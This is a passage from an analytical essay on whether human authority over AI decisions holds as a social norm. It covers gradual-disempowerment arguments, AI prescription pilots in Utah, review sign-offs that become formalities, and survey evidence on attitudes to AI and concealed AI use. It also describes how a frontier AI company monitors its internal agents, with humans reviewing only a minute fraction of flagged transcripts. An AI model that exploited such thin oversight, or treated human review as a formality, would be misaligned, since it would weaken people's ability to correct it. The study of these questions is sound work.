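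Under a restraint norm with no sanctions, where s and k are both zero, each organisation delegates as soon as its gain outweighs its scruples, whatever the others do. The norm unravels one organisation at a time and has no tipping point. It could still unravel quickly if a new system made delegation worthwhile for most organisations at once. But no organisation would be following another, and those that lost confidence in the system could return to human authority on their own.

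### Does competition push organisations to delegate?

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, a process it calls gradual disempowerment. People have some direct control over these societal systems through voting and consumer choice. The systems also serve human interests because they need human workers and human judgement, and that need shrinks as AI replaces both. In the formula's terms, better AI raises g, competitors that have delegated add pressure, and citizens and customers have less power to impose sanctions.

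This is a version of the restraint reading, in which each organisation acts sensibly and people as a whole lose control. But it's an argument about incentives, and their size is disputed.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the main replies, doubts that competition will be strong enough to make people give up control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so a few dozen people would have to agree to keep control. They would face this choice repeatedly, and cooperation can be stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This may be right about heads of state and the heads of AI companies, but it is less reassuring about the thousands of hospitals, lenders and law firms that each decide whether to delegate. In *Also very rough response*, a discussion of the reply, its author accepts that ordinary economic competition will push culture towards handing decisions to AI.

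In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors says the pressure could come from people who accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for now and their AI takes over later. Everyone who accepts makes it harder for others to refuse, because those who refuse may go out of business before they benefit from their patience. A comment in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* similarly predicts that people who let their AI systems run with less human oversight will pull ahead of more cautious people.

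In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Kulveit and colleagues never show that AI systems would collude against humans. He expects many competing systems, human owners, and lasting checks and balances. This is a reasonable objection to the prediction that all humans lose power, but the incentive to delegate doesn't depend on collusion. If anything, a more decentralised market has more competitors, which makes an agreement to hold back harder to reach.

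Other critics think that governments can deal with the problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that humans will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* responds that such answers pass the burden from one system to another, because they rely on the state to restrain the economy although the state will also depend less on people. That worry is about the long run. At present, governments clearly can impose sanctions on organisations that delegate to AI, but they can also lift those sanctions.

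Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that speeds the process up. They depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests that people would organise and resist. The formula has the same weakness, because s stays fixed however many organisations delegate. If opponents instead became angrier as delegation spread, s might start at 5 and rise by 1 for every ten percentage points of the field that delegates. With g at 4 and k at 3, the tipping point would then be 43% instead of 12.5%. A strong enough backlash could therefore offset a large improvement in AI.

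A flip could also be a good thing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what people want, could be a grave mistake. One of the paper's defenders replies that an institution's AI may be aligned with the institution rather than with the people who nominally run it. But according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules, and they would be permanently disempowered only if they lost any realistic means of recovering their influence. A hospital, for example, could break the human-authority norm every day and still be able to switch the system off.

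### Prescriptions in Utah

Medicine provides the most direct evidence on whether human authority over AI is a convention or a costly restraint. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through an AI service called Doctronic, at $4 per renewal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how the role of doctors is meant to shrink. Doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, no doctor can stop the system's decision before it takes effect, unless the system's own rules require it to call a clinician.

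American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Doctronic could launch only because Utah has a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets officials waive laws for companies testing new technology. According to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), members of the state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and 11 of them later asked the state to halt it because they were worried about side effects and drug interactions. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, attributed the resistance to health workers' economic fears and said that whoever goes first will come under attack.

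The restraint reading fits this case fairly well. The companies saw a gain in delegating before anyone else had done it, and the law and doctors' objections stood in their way. The gain is clear in a second pilot, in which the company Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) puts the app's price at about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit. Hospitals have a different reason to delegate. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035.

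Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that holds its AI system to the same standard as a physician. The system sends its renewals directly to ordinary pharmacies. If human authority in medicine were mainly a convention, we would expect a company that delegated to AI before the rest of the profession did to have trouble finding such partners. Still, this is one company handling routine renewals with a state's approval, and an insurer might respond differently to an AI system that decided on surgery.

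We can account for a legal penalty by subtracting it from g, because a fine, unlike a colleague's disapproval, doesn't weaken as more people delegate. Suppose delegating is worth 4 to a clinic and the legal penalty is 5. The clinic's net gain is −1, and with s at 5 and k at 3, the tipping point is 75%. If the state waives the penalty, the net gain rises to 4 and the tipping point immediately drops to 12.5%, even though the technology and everyone's opinions haven't changed.

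Utah has waived penalties of this kind several times. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes agreements in which regulators promised not to enforce parts of the state's medical, pharmacy and telehealth laws against particular companies. AP reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. Waivers can be temporary. Nolla's pilot, for example, runs for one year and could be extended for two more.

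The gain in Utah may be smaller than the prices suggest. According to figures that Doctronic gave the state, reported by Nonalgorithmic, the AI system completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the system and raised a safety concern. The head of Utah's AI office told AP that the system had been too cautious and often passed uncontroversial cases to doctors. A better system could complete many more requests, which would raise g without any change in the law.

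Some backlash of the kind Jedlička expects has occurred. After the licensing board protested, the state kept the Doctronic pilot but removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board now oversees the review of Nolla's prescriptions. So far, the opposition has changed the terms on which companies delegate but hasn't stopped them from delegating.

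### Keeping the signature

The formula compares open delegation with real human authority, but organisations can also let the AI system decide and keep a person's name on the result. Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name, even though no person writes it. During the pilot, a physician will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 afterwards, then check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

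*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to managers, uses a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. If an AI system chooses which options a manager sees and how to describe them, it can gain real authority even though the manager still formally makes the decision.

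A nominal human signature matters most if human authority is a convention. If insurers and clients only look for a signature, an organisation can avoid sanctions by paying someone to sign, however few others have delegated to AI. Suppose delegating is worth 2 and the signature costs 0.5. The organisation then gains 1.5 by delegating, even if it is the first to do so. Human authority could disappear without a tipping point or any visible change. To prevent this, insurers and clients would have to check whether the person who signs can refuse and sometimes does.

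Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the British monarchy, where the tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name but he has little say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Another participant in the discussion objects that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew this could happen. The comparison therefore shows that a formal title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that rulers lose power without a fight.

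### Courts, lending and software

There is much less direct evidence about other fields, so what follows is mostly inference from their incentives.

Courts probably have the highest tipping point. They don't lose cases to rivals that sentence people faster, so k is small. Judges who object on moral grounds also have a negative g. A large backlog could still make delegation attractive to the government that pays for the courts.

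Lenders compete on speed and cost, and a customer who gets a loan may not care who approved it. The law is probably a large part of why people still make these decisions. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) notes that Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. Like any legal penalty, this lowers the net gain from delegating, but a bank may be able to comply on paper by adding an employee's signature.

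Finance also has human checks that are customs in Bicchieri's sense, rather than conventions or restraints. In Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), a senior figure at the investment bank Goldman Sachs said the company used human "checkers" because the technology is probabilistic, meaning that its output can't be relied on to be right every time. A bank that checks for this reason would stop when the checks cost more than they saved.

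Software seems closest to a restraint norm without sanctions. A company that lets an AI system approve changes to its own code saves time immediately, and customers rarely know who approved a change. Unless a failure exposes the practice, hardly anyone can punish it. If so, we would expect companies to give up human approval one by one as they come to trust their systems, and to do so earlier for website layouts than for aircraft software.

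In any of these fields, the private gain may also grow because people lose the ability to check the AI's work. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing her own. Her review depends on skills she no longer practises, so it gradually becomes less useful. Her firm then has less to lose by removing her, even if the AI hasn't improved.

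## What do people expect of one another when a human signs off on an AI's decision?

If the law firm keeps its reviewer, she may go on signing AI-drafted contracts for years after she has lost the ability to judge them. We can't tell from her signature whether she signs because clients insist on it, because every other firm does it, because she thinks it is right, or because nobody has told her to stop. Human sign-off is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense only if the first two reasons, which concern other people, actually affect whether she signs.

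### Five questions for the person who signs

Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, explain how to find out which reasons for a practice matter. Their example is child marriage, for which researchers had offered a dozen explanations, from dowries to tradition. The usual surveys covered what people knew, approved of and did, but typically not what they believed about each other, so researchers couldn't use them to tell a social norm from a moral rule that many people happen to share.

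Bicchieri and colleagues therefore propose asking about each belief separately. To measure an empirical expectation, they would ask a father how many of 100 young married women in his community married before 18. To measure a normative expectation, they would ask how many of 100 older men there think early marriage is good. They would also ask what he himself thinks, what he did with his own daughters, and what he stood to gain from it.

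People can hold beliefs that don't affect what they do, so even honest answers wouldn't show whether their beliefs affect their choices. The last step is to change the beliefs, in an experiment or an invented scenario, and see whether people choose differently. The table applies this approach to a doctor who signs off on an AI system's diagnoses.

| What we need to know | A question for the doctor | Evidence so far |
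|---|---|---|
| What she does | How often do you check the AI's reading before signing? | Some, mostly from experiments |
| What she believes others do | Of 100 doctors in your field, how many check? | Almost none |
| What she thinks is right | Is it wrong to sign without checking? | Plenty, but from the public |
| What she believes others think is right | Of 100 doctors in your field, how many think it is wrong? | Almost none |
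| Whether these beliefs affect what she does | If most of them stopped checking, would you? | A little, about using AI for help |

Most of the evidence is about people's own opinions, but a norm's stability depends mainly on what the second, fourth and fifth rows describe. The "others" could also include her patients, if her beliefs about what they want affect how carefully she checks.

### What people say they want

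For Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (October 2026), researchers surveyed 3,488 US adults in June about eight tasks, including these five. The table leaves out people who chose none of the three answers.

| Task | Open to AI alone | Open to AI if a human does a final review | Not open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |
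| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 29% | 44% | 18% |

Very few people accept an AI diagnosis without a human review. Only 17% are open to AI ordering refills on its own, which is roughly what Utah's pilot is meant to lead to. But people answering a survey don't have to pay for the human review they ask for. Some of them might still choose a $5-a-month acne app over a dermatologist who charges $150.

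People give similar answers about decisions outside medicine. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involvement. The online sample wasn't random, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

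People may want a human involved even when they don't think humans make fewer mistakes. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how people would want their medical scans read if AI were proven more accurate than a human, 81% preferred a combination of the two, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, attributes this to a lack of trust in AI. People may also have a practical reason, since two readers may catch mistakes that one would miss. The result doesn't show who people think should decide when the human and the AI disagree.

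Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 2,122 US adults about a legal right to deal with a person. According to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026), 79% wanted this right in medical and mental health care, 76% in legal proceedings, and 74% in education and essential services. It was also 79% for cases where an AI "decides against you". A right to talk to a person is weaker than the human-authority norm. If a bank let AI refuse loans and gave every rejected customer an employee to talk to, a human would have the final say only if that employee could reverse the refusal.

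These surveys measure what people want for themselves, which is a rough guide to what they think is right. They don't measure what people think others want. A hospital manager might guess that 30% of patients would accept a diagnosis from AI alone, when only 3% in Pew's survey would, and so expect much less disapproval than the survey implies.

### What people do about their own health

Behaviour seems to be moving in the opposite direction. In a January survey of 1,007 US adults for Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. Yet 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. Ravi Tripathi, the hospital's chief health informatics officer, thinks enthusiasm has fallen as it does with any new technology, and expects it to recover within two to five years.

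The 51% is hard to reconcile with other surveys. Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults a few weeks earlier and found that only 25% had used AI for health information or advice, mainly to supplement their care. About 70% had used AI for any purpose, so even if Ohio State's figure covered only AI users, it would imply that about 36% of all adults had made such a decision. The two surveys probably asked different questions. In an August report by Pew Research Center (2026), 15% said they used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. We shouldn't conclude from the 51% that half of Americans have replaced their doctors with AI.

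These patients haven't broken the human-authority norm. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to stay at home with a rash has left out the doctor, but she still has the final say and can change her mind. She can also, without contradiction, want a doctor to check what a hospital's AI decides about her.

According to Rutgers, the share of adults who have used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in 2026, partly because some employers now require it. A survey by Washington AI Network and the pollster Morning Consult found that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it (*New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). Neither figure measures how often people give up the power to overrule AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes the evidence for actual delegation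 as uneven.

### How a review becomes a formality

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for people in AI decisions. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. Approving each decision gives the most control, but it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions.

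A claims handler who approves 400 refusals in eight hours, without a break, has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to read a summary, but not a medical file. The company can end the review in practice by sending her more claims, without ever deciding to abolish it.

Since a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether reviewers are paying attention, some researchers test them with AI output that contains errors. In one experiment, doctors decided whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The treatment worked equally well for both groups, but the doctors trusted the classification. In a second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and DHInsights reports that the doctors didn't notice this either. They were no better at spotting the AI's errors than the non-professionals in an earlier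 study.

Teaching doctors about AI may not keep its errors from misleading them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Doctors whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate, serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions were correct. The trial used GPT-4o, now an old model, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the result reflects the doctors more than the model. The trial was small, though, and doctors might be more careful with real patients.

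Reviewers don't always come to rely on AI more over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned toward their earlier practice. So an AI recommendation doesn't by itself make a person's review superficial.

The most extreme figures come from AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, monitors the AI agents it uses internally. Automated monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts of the agents' work, or about 100,000 a week. People review about 50 of those, which is about one in a million of all transcripts at most.

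These figures cover monitoring for harmful behaviour, not how much AI-written code a person approved. Pistillo and colleagues also report that humans still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. But AI agents now summarise and filter the safety tests behind those decisions. Someone who depends on their summaries can approve or refuse a release without a good way to tell which is right.

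### What can colleagues learn from a signature?

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases. A careful reviewer overrules it in all of those cases, while a careless one overrules it in only 1% of all cases. If a colleague looks at ten of a reviewer's decisions, the chance that she sees no overruling is about 60% if he is careful and about 90% if he is careless. If she initially thought the two were equally likely, ten decisions without an overruling should raise her estimate that he is careless only to 60%. After 100 such decisions, her estimate should be 98%.

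Someone who sees only a few signatures learns very little about whether reviewers check the AI's decisions, and can keep believing that they check everything. A colleague in the same office may learn the truth much sooner. But this also gets harder to learn as AI improves. If both the AI's errors and the reviewers' interventions become ten times rarer, the colleague needs to see ten times as many decisions to learn the same amount.

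In another report from the June survey, Pew Research Center found that 72% of Americans think it is extremely or very important for healthcare providers to say when they are using AI. Such disclosure would tell patients that a doctor had used AI, but not whether she had checked its answer.

People in an office may therefore know that their colleagues rarely check the AI's decisions, yet believe those colleagues think everyone should. *Do the Right Thing* tested what people do in such a conflict, using a game in which one person decides how to split money with another. The researchers influenced what participants expected other people to do and to approve of. When these expectations conflicted, participants' beliefs about what others did predicted their choices, while their beliefs about what others approved of had no significant additional effect. By analogy, a doctor might stop checking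 because her colleagues had stopped, even if she thought they would all consider it wrong.

Treating a patient is very different from splitting money in a laboratory, especially because a doctor may be sued. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that when a norm is burdensome to follow, believing that others follow it isn't enough, because that belief also tempts people to leave the work to them. Careful review takes time, so it probably depends on people believing that others think they should do it (normative expectations) as well as that others do it (empirical expectations), and it could fail if either belief weakened.

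### Would people change if their colleagues did?

Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) ran the closest test so far in *Would I regret being different?*. They asked people in the UK to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who could get help with a report from a senior analyst or an AI tool. They told participants which of the two the employee's manager or colleagues usually asked, and which one the employee chose. Every scenario ended with an unhappy client, and participants then rated how much they regretted the choice.

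Participants reported more regret when the employee had gone against what others did. They also reported more regret when the employee had chosen AI rather than the analyst, but this difference was smaller when using AI was normal at the firm. Whether the example came from the manager or from colleagues made no significant difference. People's discomfort about relying on AI therefore seems to depend partly on what others do. However, participants didn't make the choice themselves, and the AI only helped with a report that the employee still controlled.

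Researchers could run a similar test on human sign-off by telling doctors that either 90% or 30% of their colleagues check AI diagnoses, then asking the doctors what they would do themselves. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) measured both what people expect others to do and what they feel others expect of them, in groups that include AI. The median participant thought others contributed 40.8 units to a group project, close to the actual 41.0, and felt expected to contribute 45.6. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) compared how appropriate people found the same division of money when a human chose it and when a language model did.

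Doctors may not want to admit that they sign without checking. Bicchieri and colleagues recommend a method in which each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands tails and answers truthfully if it lands heads, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. Suppose researchers ask doctors whether they ever sign without checking, and 70% say yes. The 30% who say no must all have tossed heads. They make up about 60% of the doctors who tossed heads, so about 60% of all the doctors always check and about 40% sometimes don't.

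### What can the law keep in place?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions, with exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people can still demand that a human intervene and contest the decision themselves.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring and lending. The people who oversee them must be able to understand the systems' limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

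Laws can change what people think others consider acceptable. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) found this effect among 7,000 people in the UK, the US and China, using short scenarios about actions subject to legal thresholds, such as speed limits. However, an earlier version of the research, with about 800 people, found that laws changed social norms "often, but not always".

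Suppose half of the doctors in a hospital have stopped checking AI diagnoses. Without a law, a new doctor might conclude that nobody minds. If a law requires a real check, she still has reason to think that patients and courts expect one, and that she will have to answer for a mistake. The law can sustain her normative expectation after her empirical expectation has weakened. But if the findings of *Do the Right Thing* apply here, this may not be enough to keep her checking while her colleagues openly don't.

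The law or the hospital could help by making careful review easier to recognise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, requiring reasons for agreeing with it as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed. An audit can reveal much more than a colleague could learn from ten signatures. But publishing the results could backfire if most doctors turned out not to check, because the careful ones would learn that they were in the minority. Announcing the number of reusable mugs backfired in a similar way in the cafeteria where few people used them.

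## Do people privately accept AI decisions more than they admit?

Doctors who sign AI diagnoses without checking them have good reason to keep quiet about it, and so do doctors who check every diagnosis but privately think the hospital could let the AI system decide. If many people hid the belief that AI could be left to decide, the norm of human authority over AI would be weaker than it looks, as the governments of Eastern Europe were in Kuran's account. There is good evidence that people hide their use of AI, but very little on whether they also hide a willingness to let it make the final decision.

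### How do researchers measure what people hide?

People tend to adjust their answers towards what they think others approve of, which researchers call social desirability bias. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compare people's answers with records of what they did. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of those that evaded tax denied it. People may misreport because they fear punishment, fear what others will think, or don't want to admit something to themselves. Hiding an answer from the researcher can help with the first two reasons but not the third.

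The Saudi researchers checked their results with a list experiment, which hides each person's answers in a total. Suppose 500 doctors read four harmless statements, such as "I often work nights", and report only how many are true of them. Another 500 read the same four plus "I would let an AI's diagnosis take effect with no doctor able to overrule it". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of doctors agree with the extra statement, although nobody can tell which ones. If only 10% agree when asked directly, about 20% of doctors are hiding their view.

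That estimate is imprecise. If the totals in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question to the same 1,000 doctors. Some people also miscount, or give a plausible number without reading the list. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that checked list experiments against individual records, and the list was less accurate than a direct question in both. Among the Ugandan businesses, the list's false positive rate was about 18%, compared with 5% for the direct question.

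Randomised response uses chance, such as the coin toss that Bicchieri recommends, to hide each person's answer. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) describes a version in which nobody has to give an incriminating answer. A doctor reads the sensitive statement and a harmless one, such as "I was born in January or February", and says only whether her answers to the two are the same or different. About one person in six was born in those months, so if 30% of doctors agree with the sensitive statement, about 63% will say "the same". Researchers can work backwards from that figure to estimate how many agree.

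Careless answers can distort this calculation. Suppose no doctor agrees with the sensitive statement, but a fifth of them answer at random. About 77% will then say "the same", and the formula will put agreement at 10%. Carelessness therefore raises the estimate when a behaviour is rare, yet researchers often take a higher estimate of an embarrassing behaviour as a sign that people answered more honestly. People may also distrust the method. In one set of experiments that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, more than 79% of participants said they understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous.

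Researchers can also ask people about their peers, since it is easier to say that a friend cheats than to admit to cheating. Pluralistic ignorance can make these answers unreliable, because people may be wrong about their peers. Some researchers ask one group how many others would say they agree with something, and another group how many would truly agree. A large difference suggests that people suspect each other of hiding their real views, but the suspicion could be mistaken.

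Paying people for accurate guesses about others' views gives them a reason to think harder. But researchers usually score the guesses against what those others reported, so if the others lied, people earn money for predicting the false answers.

Behavioural logs, such as records from an AI tool or a hospital's computers, don't depend on people reporting their own behaviour honestly. But they miss what people do on their own phones, and people may behave differently if they know they are being recorded. Logs also don't record opinions. A log might show that a doctor accepted 400 AI diagnoses in a row, but not whether she agreed with them, was too tired to check, or would like to stop checking.

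### Are the students hiding their own use or misjudging their friends'?

*Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) reports a survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates in early 2025. About 60% said they used AI, and about 90% said the average student did. In *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (Chicago Booth Review, 2025), Alex Imas says that when students estimated how often they used it, the most common answer was zero to one day a week, while the median estimate for a typical friend was four to five days.

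Imas thinks close to 90% of students actually use AI, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on laptops when he walks around during his lectures. If he is right, about a third of the students who use AI denied it in an anonymous survey.

But the Princeton students gave the same pattern of answers about drinking. Prentice and Miller took students' reports about themselves as honest and inferred that they misjudged their peers, whereas Ling and colleagues take the reports about peers as roughly right and infer that students misreport their own behavior. The two percentages fit either explanation, or a mixture of both. As The Hechinger Report points out, students hear others talk about ChatGPT and see it on their screens, which could make its use seem more common than it is.

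Part of the gap may come from how the question was worded. University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* argues that the two figures should be about equal, since every respondent is also somebody's peer. That would be true if students had estimated what percentage of their peers use AI. But if they were asked whether the average student uses it, as The Hechinger Report describes, every student could truthfully answer yes even if only 60% do. The answers about days per week don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that some students are mistaken or dishonest.

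To find out which, Ling and colleagues showed the result to another 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain it. Most pointed to shame, saying that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone. One thought instead that only a small group relied on AI for coursework, which led some students to assume that most did. These answers favour concealment, but they are students' opinions about other students, and the question is whether such opinions are accurate.

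*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that over 80% of students surveyed at another selective American college that winter said they used AI for academic work. The researchers presented the survey as being about technology in general, so students had less reason to be guarded. If the true figure in Chicago was also 80%, a quarter of AI users there hid their use, and students' estimate of their peers' use was about ten points too high. Both explanations would then be partly right. The comparison is rough because the colleges differ and only 23% of students answered the second survey.

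*Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) also asks students about themselves and their peers, and treats the whole difference between the two answers as an "underreporting index". The index can be no more accurate than students' knowledge of each other.

Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026), in *Are they just delegating?*, found that people in universities seem to misjudge each other's use of AI. They asked 236 teachers and students in Germany how often they used AI for six tasks, such as writing and coding, and how much of the result was the AI's work, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each group also predicted the other's answers and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Predictions of the AI's share of the work were off by about 26 points on average. Both groups mostly guessed too high. Teachers expected students to delegate a lot to AI, while students expected teachers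 to use it much as students did.

However, the German researchers scored the teachers' predictions against students' self-reports. If students understated how much they left to AI, the predictions were more accurate than the teachers' bonuses suggested. Albers and colleagues recommend that future studies compare people's answers with usage logs.

### How much AI cheating do students admit to?

Students have more reason to lie about cheating with AI than about ordinary AI use. Nguyen and Goto (2024) ran a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates, in which students reported how many statements on a list applied to them but not which ones, and only some students' lists included cheating with AI. The study estimated that almost three times as many students had cheated with AI as admitted it when asked directly. This is some of the best evidence of concealment, because it doesn't depend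 on what students believe about each other. Still, students who pick a number without counting may pick a higher one when the list is longer, so the true ratio could be lower.

Indirect methods don't always give high figures. Igor Chirikov, whom Kapoor interviewed, led a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. Using an indirect method, his team estimated that at least 9% of students who used AI had cheated with it, and that the figure was 26% among daily users. Chirikov calls these numbers conservative because they count only students who realised that what they did wasn't allowed. By contrast, *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) reports that in an ordinary survey, about a third of students who had generated code with AI admitted to plagiarism. Only one of the 15 students invited to discuss it in an interview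 agreed.

These surveys defined cheating differently and questioned different groups, so we can't use them to calculate how much students hide in general. The refusals suggest that students will disclose things on an anonymous form that they won't tell a person.

### What does it cost to admit using AI?

Some people say they hide their use of AI. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 chatbot users reported having used one secretly. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), most of the 19 computing students interviewed hid their use from classmates and instructors, some by closing tabs or dimming their screens. Eight felt comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. Students who are this selective will each see only part of their classmates' AI use.

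People have reason to be careful about admitting that they use AI at work. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. It found that people who use AI at work expect others to think less of them, and that others do. In an earlier version of the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), participants judged employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got help elsewhere. In a hiring task with money at stake, participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

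People can be penalized for using AI even when their work is just as good. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of code. Those who believed its writer had used AI rated the writer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (University of Kent) reports that people object much less to using AI for practical jobs, such as coding or scheduling, than for social tasks, where using it suggests that a person doesn't care.

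None of these people gave up the final say. They risk disapproval because doing less of the work themselves breaks a norm about effort or honesty. Someone could hide her use of AI and still sincerely believe that humans should have the final say.

People can also feel pressure to overstate their acceptance of AI. Imas notes that an employee whose company encourages AI might claim to use it more than she does. Similarly, a doctor who thinks an AI system shouldn't decide anything may keep quiet if her hospital is enthusiastic about AI. In the survey of clinicians described below, 89% said they had used AI for work in the past year, so most are evidently willing to tell a pollster that they use it.

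### What do patients accept, and what do doctors think they accept?

The closest evidence on authority comes from two surveys by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, one of 5,330 US adults and one of 1,007 clinicians. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) gives these figures for the share of patients comfortable with each arrangement.

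| Decision | AI decides, but a doctor can overrule it | Doctor decides with AI's help | AI decides without a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or treatment | 56% | Not reported | 9% |
| Reviewing medical images | 53% | 52% | 13% |
| Choosing medication | 49% | 45% | 11% |

Patients were about as comfortable with AI making the decision as with a doctor making it, as long as the doctor could overrule the AI. Few were comfortable without a doctor, which fits the 3% in Pew Research Center's survey who were open to AI making a diagnosis alone. These answers match the human-authority norm quite closely. Patients seem to care less about who proposes a decision than about whether a person can reverse it.

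Although 56% of patients were comfortable with AI making decisions as long as a doctor could overrule them, only 36% of doctors thought that most of their patients would be. Thompson calls this a 20-point gap, but the first figure is a share of patients and the second is a share of doctors who held a belief about most of their patients. If every doctor had known that 56% of patients were comfortable, 100% of doctors would have said that most were.

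We also can't tell from the 36% how far off the doctors were. Suppose their estimates of the percentage of comfortable patients follow a bell curve, with 36% of the estimates above one half. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the average estimate is about 46%, not far below the truth. If it is 30 points, the average is about 39%. A doctor may also have been right about her own patients, who could be older or sicker than the adults in the other survey.

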